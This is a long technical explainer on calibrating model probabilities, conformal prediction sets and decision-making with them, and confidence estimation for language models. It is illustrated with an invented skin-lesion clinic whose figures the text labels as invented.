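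Uncertainty is the score for stating 71% every time. It equals 0.71 × 0.29, because the model was right on 71 of the 100 lesions. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall 71%, and equals 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.71)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.71)². It reflects discrimination, so higher is better. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05², so lower is better despite the name.

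Correcting the probabilities can remove at most the 0.0145. It can't add resolution, because the correction uses no information about a lesion beyond the model's stated probability. The best score this clinic can get without a better model is therefore 0.2035.

### Four corrections

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its 90% predictions are right 75% of the time while its 60% predictions are right 65% of the time. A 90% prediction corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the scores. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.1, which gives the correct 75%, but it also lowers 60% to 55%, increasing that error from 5 points to 10. Any temperature above 1 moves both predictions towards 50%, and any temperature below 1 moves both away from it, so no single temperature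 can correct both errors.

Developers choose the temperature that gives the true labels the highest probability overall. For these 100 lesions it is about 1.9, a compromise between the two groups. Temperature scaling never changes which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns, however, that calibrating an ensemble's members separately before averaging them may change the ensemble's answer.

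Platt scaling learns two numbers, a and b, and replaces the score gap z with a × z + b. In the example, a = 0.27 and b = 0.51 give 75% and 65%, which match the observed frequencies in both groups. Platt scaling also helps when the model overstates the risk of cancer at every level, because b can raise or lower every probability, while temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%.

Histogram binning replaces every stated value in a bin with the frequency observed there, which again gives 75% and 65%. Isotonic regression also outputs observed frequencies, but it chooses the bins itself so that a higher stated value never gets a lower corrected one. If the model had been right on 32 of the 40 lesions at 60%, that group would have been more accurate than the group at 90%. Isotonic regression would then merge the two and output 77% for both. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes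 that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the predictions, but that it overfits more easily.

The last three corrections look perfect partly because the example has only two stated probabilities, and partly because they were fitted and tested on the same 100 lesions. A fair test requires lesions that were not used to fit them.

### How much calibration data each correction needs

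Corrections that have more to learn need more labelled cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical recipe tested on one model's data, found that temperature scaling performed close to its best with only 10 labelled cases in each group it corrected. Platt scaling overtook it at about 40, and histogram binning and isotonic regression needed even more. These numbers are meant as orders of magnitude for that model's data.

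*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) also shows theoretically that a scaling method needs on the order of 1/ε² cases to reach a calibration error of ε, provided that its curve can fit the true pattern, while histogram binning with B bins needs about B times as many. The paper proposes a hybrid that fits a curve first and then averages the curve's outputs within each bin. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the hybrid's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

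Forty lesions are probably too few for the clinic, because on average fewer than two of them would be cancers. Near the 5% referral threshold, estimating a frequency with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 cases in that bin alone, so ten equally full bins would need 4,750. Guo and colleagues used calibration sets of 872 to 25,000 cases. Labels are also hardest to get where the clinic needs them most, because patients who go home usually have no biopsy.

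### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on binary classification tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older, less accurate 5-layer network. They argue that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

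Scaling with a single temperature parameter cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling, raised the ECE to 25.5%. It had to learn 10,100 parameters for 100 categories from only 5,000 images.

Some newer image models are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three recent designs tested on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the transformer. A clinic choosing between two models should therefore compare them after correction.

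Hekler and colleagues also tested four medical collections, including 10,015 images of skin lesions. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections on these, although isotonic regression and a smooth curve called a spline had done better on ImageNet. The improvement was about as large for skin lesions as for everyday photographs, but smaller for breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The Pap smear paper reports a stronger result from its team's earlier work on cervical cells, in which temperature scaling reduced ECE by 85% to 95% for every network tested.

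*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering nearly 2,000 pairings of a model and a dataset, none involving language models. For problems with two possible answers, Platt scaling and two close relatives worked best on average. Binning methods often made the predictions worse. Correction consistently helped image networks, but no method reliably improved the probabilities from older models for tabular data.

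A version of matrix scaling with penalties that constrain its many parameters performed best when there were more than two possible answers. Guo and colleagues had concluded that simple corrections work best, but the newer results suggest that matrix scaling did poorly more because it lacked suitable penalties than because it had many parameters.

### What a low ECE can hide

Binning looks much better when measured by ECE. On photographs of cars, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.7% after histogram binning and 2.4% after temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues also found that binning ranked well on ECE, even though it worsened the predictions' Brier score. The worked example shows how the two measures can disagree.

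| Correction | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.11 | 0.2180 |
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.2075 |
| Always state 71% | 71% | 71% | 0 | 0.2059 |
| Platt scaling, binning or isotonic regression | 75% | 65% | 0 | 0.2035 |

*The invented 100 lesions, with each correction fitted and tested on the same cases.*

Stating 71% every time is as uninformative as the constant 4% in the first section, yet it has a perfect ECE, the same as the exact correction. Its Brier score is worse than the exact correction's, but only by 0.0024, which is the resolution lost by always giving the same number. It still has a better Brier score than temperature 2, because this model's confidence had so little resolution to begin with. Berta and colleagues therefore rank corrections by how much they improve the Brier score.

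Binning can also hide errors. If all 100 lesions go into one bin, the average confidence is 78% and the accuracy is 71%. The ECE falls to 0.07 because the underconfidence at 60% cancels part of the overconfidence at 90%. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. For one recalibrated network on ImageNet, the measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

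Finer bins bring the opposite problem, because with few cases in each bin, chance alone produces gaps. Suppose the corrected model is perfectly calibrated at 75% and 65%. On 100 new lesions, divided 60 and 40 as before, its ECE would still average about 0.05. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimate from meteorology that subtracts the gap expected by chance. It lowers the uncorrected model's reliability term from 0.0145 to about 0.010. The 40 lesions at 60% contribute a negative amount because their 5-point gap is smaller than chance would typically produce. The clinic therefore has almost no evidence that its model is underconfident at 60%, though it has good evidence that the model is overconfident at 90%.

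*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) compared three networks and found that the choice of bins can change which model looks better calibrated. Simeone notes that no set of bins can both average out the noise and be fine enough to locate the errors.

### Measures without bins

A tiny change in a model's predictions can also make ECE jump, a flaw that *How Flawed Is ECE?* analyses. Suppose half the lesions in a collection are cancers and a model states 50% for all of them. Its ECE is 0. If it instead states 50.1% for the cancers and 49.9% for the rest, the exact ECE is almost 0.5, although the change is too small for a doctor to notice.

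*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) introduces SmoothECE, which avoids the jump by replacing bins with a weighted average in which nearby predictions count more than distant ones. The analyst doesn't have to choose the smoothing width because, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method searches for the width that equals the resulting SmoothECE. A badly calibrated model therefore gets more smoothing than a well-calibrated one. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the cases shows how uncertain the result is.

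*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* develops another option, which is to plot a running total. The analyst sorts the cases by stated confidence and adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers of correct answers. In the example, the model was right on 26 of the lesions at 60%, against an expected 24, so the line climbs to +2. At 90% it was right on 45, against an expected 54, so the line drops by 9 to −7. A steep stretch marks a range where the probabilities are wrong, and the analyst doesn't have to choose bins or a width to find it.

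### Decision calibration

As with the referral threshold, a calibration error matters only when it changes a decision, so the same correction can help with one decision and harm another. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a second opinion, which is always correct, costs 0.2. At a stated 90%, the doctor accepts the model's answer, expecting a cost of 0.10. The true expected cost is 0.25, so skipping the second opinion loses an average of 0.05 per lesion. Temperature 2 corrects this decision. But if a second opinion costs 0.42, the original model leads to the right choice for both the 90% and 60% groups, and temperature 2 makes the second choice worse. It lowers 60% to 55%, so the doctor pays for second opinions on lesions whose true expected cost is only 0.35, losing an average of 0.07 on each.

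Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore define calibration by the decisions people will take. Let ℓ be a loss function and δ the rule that picks an action from the stated probabilities. A model is decision calibrated for a set of losses and their best rules if, for every pairing with the same actions,

average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ) = average of ℓ(Y, δ),

where Y is the true diagnosis and Ŷ is a diagnosis drawn at random from the stated probabilities. The doctor can work out the left side before any diagnosis arrives. The right side is what the decisions really cost.

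If the set contains every loss with a given number of actions, the condition requires the average stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies among the cases that a rule sends to each action. Suppose that 900 lesions fall below the invented clinic's 5% referral threshold, with an average stated risk of 2%, and 18 are cancers. Another 100 lie above it, with an average of 22%, and 22 are cancers. Both groups match, so if a missed cancer counts as a loss of 19 and a needless referral as a loss of 1, the clinic can correctly forecast a total loss of 18 × 19 + 78 = 420.

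Decision calibration guarantees that the forecast loss matches the actual loss on average, and that a doctor using the forecasts couldn't do better by switching to a decision rule designed for another loss in the set.

Decision calibration can require less data than full calibration. Zhao and colleagues used a collection of 10,015 skin lesion images covering seven diagnoses. Full calibration requires the right frequencies for each list of seven probabilities the model uses, and there are 8,008 possible lists even with every probability rounded to the nearest tenth. Decision calibration for a few actions needs far fewer cases, because the number required grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diagnoses. With just two diagnoses, matching the averages at every possible threshold amounts to full calibration, so a clinic saves data only if it settles on a few thresholds.

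The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues finds the decision rule under which stated and observed frequencies differ most, shifts the probabilities in each of that rule's groups by the group's average error, and repeats. On skin-lesion images, with three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, about five rounds brought forecast losses much closer to real losses than temperature scaling alone had. The decisions improved only slightly, so a hospital would gain more in forecasting its losses than in choosing treatments.

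It does not guarantee that the stated risks within each group are accurate. The averages would still match if 100 of the 900 lesions below the threshold had a stated risk of 3% and a true risk of 8%, as long as the model overstated the risk of the other 800 enough to compensate. Those 100 patients should have been referred. As with ordinary calibration, the guarantee also no longer holds when the doctor takes the patient's age or history into account. Calibration within groups, covered in a later section, addresses part of that problem.

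*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proposes a worst-case measure for vendors that do not know which decisions their customers will make. The measure is the most that anyone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the stated probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that keep this kind of guarantee and that an auditor can estimate from a limited number of cases.

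## Building prediction sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

A corrected probability is still an estimate, and a clinic with few labelled cases can't be sure how accurate it is. Conformal prediction offers a more limited guarantee, but one that holds even with little data and a poor model. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, and the user chooses in advance how often, on average, the set must contain the true answer. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders developed the method in the late 1990s.

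### The procedure

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, relies on calibration data. The clinic first chooses α, the acceptable share of cases in which the set omits the true answer, so α is 0.1 for 90% coverage. The rest takes four steps.

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits the case badly. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
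3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label. The set consists of all labels that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the invented clinic's model now distinguishes three diagnoses, and the clinic has 19 calibration lesions. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

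| | Harmless mole | Melanoma | Basal-cell carcinoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Mole |
| Lesion 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Mole, melanoma |

*Invented probabilities. Basal-cell carcinoma is a common, slow-growing skin cancer.*

With fewer than nine calibration cases, the position in step 3 would exceed n, so there would be no threshold and every set would have to list every diagnosis. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 cases.

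A set can also be empty. If the threshold were 0.30, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.70 to be included, and lesion 2 has none that high. Developers often add the most likely diagnosis to an empty set, which can't reduce coverage.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Patients drawn at random from one population meet this condition. Suppose we knew the new patient's true diagnosis and could compute its score too, giving us 20 scores, and suppose no two are equal.

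1. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20.
2. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest.
3. If it is among them, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it. The threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration score, must lie above it, so the true diagnosis enters the set.
4. If it is not among them, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it. The threshold does too, so the set misses the true diagnosis.

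The coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%. In general, the coverage is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The proof also shows why step 3 uses n + 1. The 17th smallest score would cover 17 of the 19 calibration lesions (89%) but only 17/20 of new ones (85%).

This argument holds even for a bad model, which makes the sets larger or less useful but doesn't make them miss more often. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even random scores would give valid coverage. The sets would be random lists of labels, long enough to contain the truth 90% of the time. The training data can come from a different population, as long as the calibration cases resemble the new ones. A new camera would break that condition,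 and a later section covers methods for changing data.

### Scores that adapt to hard cases

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The score used above, 1 minus the probability, tends to give the smallest sets on average. But Angelopoulos and Bates note that these sets often contain the true answer too rarely in hard cases and more often than necessary in easy ones. For example, if the model divided its probability equally among seven diagnoses, each would get about 14%, and a 15% cut-off would leave the set empty.

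Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead score a label by adding its probability to the probabilities of all labels ranked above it. To build a set, the method adds labels from the most likely downwards until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, lesion 1 still gets only "mole", because that label's probability is 0.92. Lesion 2 now gets all three diagnoses, because the top two add up to only 0.88. APS sets the threshold from calibration data because the model's probabilities are seldom exactly right. If they were, a threshold of 0.90 would give every case at least 90% coverage.

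APS can produce very long sets when there are hundreds of possible labels, because many tiny and unreliable probabilities go into the total. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) discourage long sets by adding a penalty to the score of every label below a chosen rank, and the penalty grows with each further rank. The penalty would make little difference with only three possible diagnoses.

Developers can also train a model to produce smaller sets. In *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* (2025), ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage averaged about 5.5 of the ten labels in CIFAR-10. Extra training reduced this to between 1.1 and 1.2. But smaller sets can come with higher entropy, meaning that the predicted probabilities are more spread out. In one training run on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, entropy fell from 6.3 to 1.1 while the average set grew from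 17.3 labels to 58.6. Set size alone is therefore a poor measure of how certain a model is.

### Intervals for quantities

The same procedure works for predicting numbers, such as the thickness of a melanoma. The simplest score is the distance between the predicted and the true thickness. If the threshold is 0.2 mm, every patient gets an interval of the prediction plus or minus 0.2 mm, however easy or hard the case is to predict.

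Conformalized quantile regression lets the width vary. The developer trains a model to predict two values for each lesion, one that the true thickness should fall below 5% of the time and one that it should fall below 95% of the time. The training loss for the upper value penalises a guess that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, and the lower value has the opposite penalty. The range between the two should contain 90% of true values, but the model may have learned them badly. The score therefore measures how far the truth lies outside the range:

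score = max(lower − truth, truth − upper).

In an invented example, the model predicts a thickness of 0.3 to 0.6 mm. A true thickness of 0.7 mm scores 0.1 because it lies 0.1 mm above the range, and a true thickness of 0.5 mm scores −0.1 because it lies 0.1 mm inside the nearer end. If the threshold from the calibration melanomas is 0.1 mm, the clinic widens every range by 0.1 mm at each end, so this one becomes 0.2 to 0.7 mm. A negative threshold would narrow the ranges.

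### What 90% coverage does not guarantee

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. Once the clinic has collected its 19 lesions, the long-run coverage of its threshold is fixed and may be above or below 90%. There is about an 8% chance that coverage is below 80%, which happens if at least 18 of the 19 come from the 80% of cases with the lowest scores. With 500 calibration cases, a number Angelopoulos and Bates suggest as an example, the standard deviation of the long-run coverage is about 1.3 percentage points.

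Prediction sets can also meet the target for average coverage while failing completely on the cases that matter most. The earlier model gives each of the clinic's 1,000 patients a 4% risk of cancer, so "benign" always scores 0.04 and "cancer" always scores 0.96. With a large calibration set, the threshold will be 0.04, and every patient's prediction set will contain only "benign". Coverage is 96%, comfortably above the target, but the sets miss all 40 cancers.

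The clinic can prevent this by calibrating a separate threshold for each diagnosis. At least 90% of patients with cancer would then have "cancer" in their prediction set. With the constant model, every set would contain both answers, which at least shows that the model's predictions contain no information about individual patients. Separate thresholds also require more data, because getting 19 cancer cases for calibration would take about 475 patients.

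The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets of each size. Suppose 30% of lesions get a set with all three diagnoses. Those sets always include the correct diagnosis, so the remaining sets need to include it only 86% of the time for the average to reach 90%. A doctor who sees a set containing only "mole" and assumes it has a 90% chance of being right would be too optimistic. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients, which a later section discusses.

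Ideally, the doctor would have 90% coverage for patients exactly like the one in the room. Hullman and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Barber and co-authors that no method can guarantee this with usefully small sets unless it makes assumptions about the data. No two photographs are identical, so the calibration data contain no other case exactly like this patient's. Without assuming that similar photographs have similar diagnoses, the clinic can't learn anything about this case from the others. If the model used only a few categories, such as the part of the body, the clinic could calibrate each category separately.

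Hullman and colleagues add that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of thinking that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

### Is there a best way to use a set?

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, because the set doesn't rank its members. They describe several strategies a person might follow. At the invented clinic, these strategies can lead to opposite decisions, for example when the set contains only "mole", the target coverage is 90%, and a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral.

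A doctor who treats the set as a complete list of possibilities sends the patient home. A second doctor interprets 90% coverage as a 10% chance that the diagnosis is outside the set, and refers the patient because 10% is above the 5% threshold. This doctor would refer everyone for the same reason. A third doctor looks up how often past patients with the set "mole" turned out to have cancer, then sends the patient home if the rate is 2% and refers them if it is 8%.

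The third approach gives the lowest average loss for someone who sees only the set, but Hullman and colleagues warn that it is prone to overfitting when there are many labels. The number of possible non-empty sets grows quickly, from seven with three diagnoses to 1,023 with ten. The approach also gives less reason to use sets, because the doctor is using a probability and the set only groups similar patients.

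Printing the model's probabilities beside the labels restores the ranking, but the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to those probabilities, so they still need the corrections described in the previous section. The probabilities can also show that a smaller set is not always more helpful. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* compares a set containing diabetes and asthma at 40% each with a set containing diabetes at 60% and asthma and stroke at 10% each. The second set has more labels, but diabetes is clearly the most likely.

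Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid prediction sets. When there are a thousand possible labels, nobody has time to consider them all, and a shortlist saves attention even if there is no single best way to use it. A later section covers experiments in which people used prediction sets.

### The case for planning for the worst

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) identifies the cautious decision-maker from the first section as someone for whom prediction sets are the right summary. This person wants the best result that can be guaranteed with a chosen probability, known in finance as the value at risk. Given a set, they should choose the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is least bad. For lesion 2, the worst-case loss is 19 for sending the patient home and 1 for referral, so the doctor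 refers the patient.

The set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the result can't be worse than the worst case the doctor planned for. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that this rule is the best choice for such a person if the set and its coverage are all they know.

More surprisingly, they show that with a well-designed set, the worst-case rule gives as good an average guarantee as anyone could get by knowing the full distribution of diagnoses. For each patient, the best possible policy chooses an action and guarantees some minimum result. Suppose the set contains every diagnosis for which that action does at least that well. The worst case in this set is then no worse than the guaranteed result, so the worst-case rule gives at least as good a guarantee.

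This equivalence applies only to sets designed around the costs of the particular decision. A standard set built from 1 minus the probability still has the 90% guarantee, but a different set may guarantee a better result for that decision.

The larger problem is that value at risk does not measure how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes are. For lesion 1, the prediction set contains only "mole", so the patient goes home under the worst-case rule, even though the model's 8% risk of cancer is above the referral threshold.

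If the clinic chose 95% coverage instead, and the sets had that coverage for every patient, the worst-case rule would refer anyone whose risk of cancer exceeded 5%, just as the expected-cost rule does. But the 5% would come from α, not from the costs. If the clinic decided that a missed cancer was 99 times as bad as a needless referral, the expected-cost threshold would fall to 1%, while the worst-case threshold would stay at 5%.

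### Counting the harm outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this weakness. They look for the action with the lowest expected loss when the probabilities are as unfavourable as the coverage allows. For each action, that loss is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. For the set "mole" with α = 0.1, sending the patient home gives 0 + 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, and referral gives 1. The doctor should refer. With α = 0.05, sending the patient home gives 0.95 and becomes the better choice. The set "mole" therefore justifies sending someone home only if α is below 1/19, or about 5.3%, which gives the clinic a reason for choosing one coverage level over another.

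The derivation assumes that coverage holds for each patient, which no method can guarantee. With ordinary prediction sets, the rule needs support from experiments.

Both teams used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, including no action and additional testing. Kiyani and colleagues compared their method with a rule that selects the action with the highest expected utility according to calibrated probabilities. That rule selected no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. Their method reduced this to below 10% at α = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

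The chosen utilities explain much of this result, so it is weaker evidence against relying on probabilities than it looks. For a patient with COVID-19, taking no action scored 0 and testing scored 8, while for a healthy patient, no action scored 10 and testing scored 4. If these are the only two diagnoses and actions, maximizing expected utility means testing only once the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. Anyone who considers a missed case a critical mistake should choose utilities that reflect this.

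Wang and Dobriban repeated the experiment with ten times the loss for severe mistakes, which lowers the 43% to about 6%. The losses from Kiyani and colleagues' method then rose sharply as α increased. Wang and Dobriban's method remained stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss was nearly as low as that of the expected-utility rule. So when the losses assigned to mistakes are realistic and the probabilities are well calibrated, a prediction set may offer little advantage to someone who cares about average loss.

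### Making each action safe

A guarantee that holds on average over all decisions may fail for one particular action. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets lead it to operate on 100 of 1,000 patients (again, invented figures). The sets could miss the truth for 50 of those 100 patients and 45 of the other 900, and overall coverage would still be 90.5%.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the chosen coverage separately among the patients who receive each action. This is difficult because the sets determine the actions, so changing a patient's set can move that patient to another group. The equivalence between sets and decisions also weakens. The best sets still produce a safe policy, but there may be a better safe policy that no such sets produce.

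On the chest X-rays, Zhu and colleagues' method was the only one tested that achieved the target coverage for every action. It also chose quarantine, an action the earlier methods never selected, for 2.7% of patients. But at 95% coverage, its sets contained an average of 3.4 of the four possible diagnoses, compared with 3.3 for the earlier method of Kiyani and colleagues. A computer can still use such sets to choose a safe action, but a doctor who wanted a shortlist would learn very little from them.

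All these rules assume that the action doesn't change the outcome being predicted. This is true of referring a patient to check whether a lesion is cancer, but not of choosing a treatment, which can affect whether the patient recovers. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to actions that affect the outcome by giving each action its own set of likely outcomes. A doctor deciding between surgery and medication would choose the treatment whose set has the better worst-case recovery.

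## Getting confidence estimates from language models

Most of the methods so far are designed for models that pick from a fixed list of labels, but a language model writes text. If the doctor at the invented clinic describes a lesion to a language model and asks for the most likely diagnosis, the reply might be "melanoma", "this looks like a malignant melanoma" or a full page of advice. It usually comes without a probability that the diagnosis is right.

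### Why free text is harder than a list of labels

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. If it would write "melanoma" 40% of the time and "malignant melanoma" 30% of the time, the diagnosis has a probability of 70%, which is higher than the probability of either wording. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list every correct wording and add up the probabilities.

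A long reply can mix true and false claims. If it gives the right diagnosis but the wrong dose of a cream, a single confidence estimate for the whole reply has no clear meaning. Developers can split the reply into claims and estimate confidence in each one, but they have to decide what counts as a claim.

Another obstacle is that companies selling access to language models usually hide the probabilities the models assign to their words, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* Customers can then estimate confidence only by asking the same question repeatedly or by asking the model how confident it is.

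### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers always score low on this measure, so researchers often average over the tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use the formula

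confidence = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n],

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the formula gives 0.71. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by this number.

These measures take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But they reflect how predictable the wording is, so a correct diagnosis can score low because there were several good ways to phrase it, and a common misconception can score high because the same sentence appeared many times in the training data.

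P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the problem that an answer's probability depends on its wording. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence estimate.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model normally chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The share of repeated answers that agree with the one the doctor received is a simple measure of confidence. It works without access to token probabilities, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

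Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the samples by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a second model usually makes that judgement. Suppose the clinic's doctor collects ten samples. Seven mean melanoma, two mean seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) and one means an ordinary mole. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

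−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit used earlier. Grouping makes a large difference here. If all ten samples had different wordings, the entropy of the wordings would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though seven of them gave the same diagnosis.

Semantic entropy has one value per question, whichever answer the model gives. It is 0.80 nats whether the doctor reads "melanoma" or "mole", even though seven of the ten samples support "melanoma" and only one supports "mole". Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty over all possible answers. The doctor needs the confidence estimate to judge the reply on the screen, and the uncertainty estimate to decide whether the question needs a specialist.

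Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors. If all ten samples are "mole" but the lesion is a melanoma, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 nats, the same as for ten correct answers. Ensembles have this weakness too when every member learns the same wrong rule. Samples can also agree when the question has no correct answer. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

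Ten samples can also agree by chance. If the model gives a different diagnosis 10% of the time, about 35% of ten-sample sets will not include that diagnosis (0.9¹⁰).

For long replies, researchers can measure agreement sentence by sentence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample several more replies and have another model check whether each one contradicts a given sentence of the original. The sentence's confidence is 1 minus the share of replies that contradict it. If six of ten new replies contradict the dose in the doctor's answer and none contradicts the diagnosis, the confidence is 0.4 for the dose and 1 for the diagnosis.

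### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, to predict whether its answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained a probe on 2,000 trivia questions that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had answered, then tested it on 1,000 others. Cacioli scored the probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

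The probe scored 0.805, compared with 0.701 for a measure of spread in the first token's probabilities and 0.554 for the confidence the model stated in its reply. The model's activations therefore held information about correctness that was missing from its stated confidence. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, so its stated confidence was of little use for ranking them.

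The same paper reports a score of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but it was calculated by counting how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A clinic has no answer key, so it can only count how many samples agree. The model answered 48% of the 2,000 training questions correctly in all ten samples and 36% correctly in none. For that 36%, low agreement can reveal the errors only if the wrong answers differ from one another.

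A probe requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial models don't provide. Training it also requires labelled answers, preferably to questions like the clinic's own. Kossen and colleagues developed a version that predicts semantic entropy instead of correctness. It requires no labelled answers and, once trained, no repeated sampling, but like semantic entropy itself, it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

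### Asking the model for a number

Verbalized confidence is the easiest estimate to get. The user asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model gives both in one reply. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 this way. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they answered 79% of questions correctly.

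The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia, which the average does not show. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for each guess. For the one-year range, the models' estimates averaged 34%, but the correct probability was about 10%.

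A simple explanation is that stated confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Because calibration varies with difficulty, a clinic that tested a model on common rashes might conclude that the model is underconfident, then find it badly overconfident about rare tumours.

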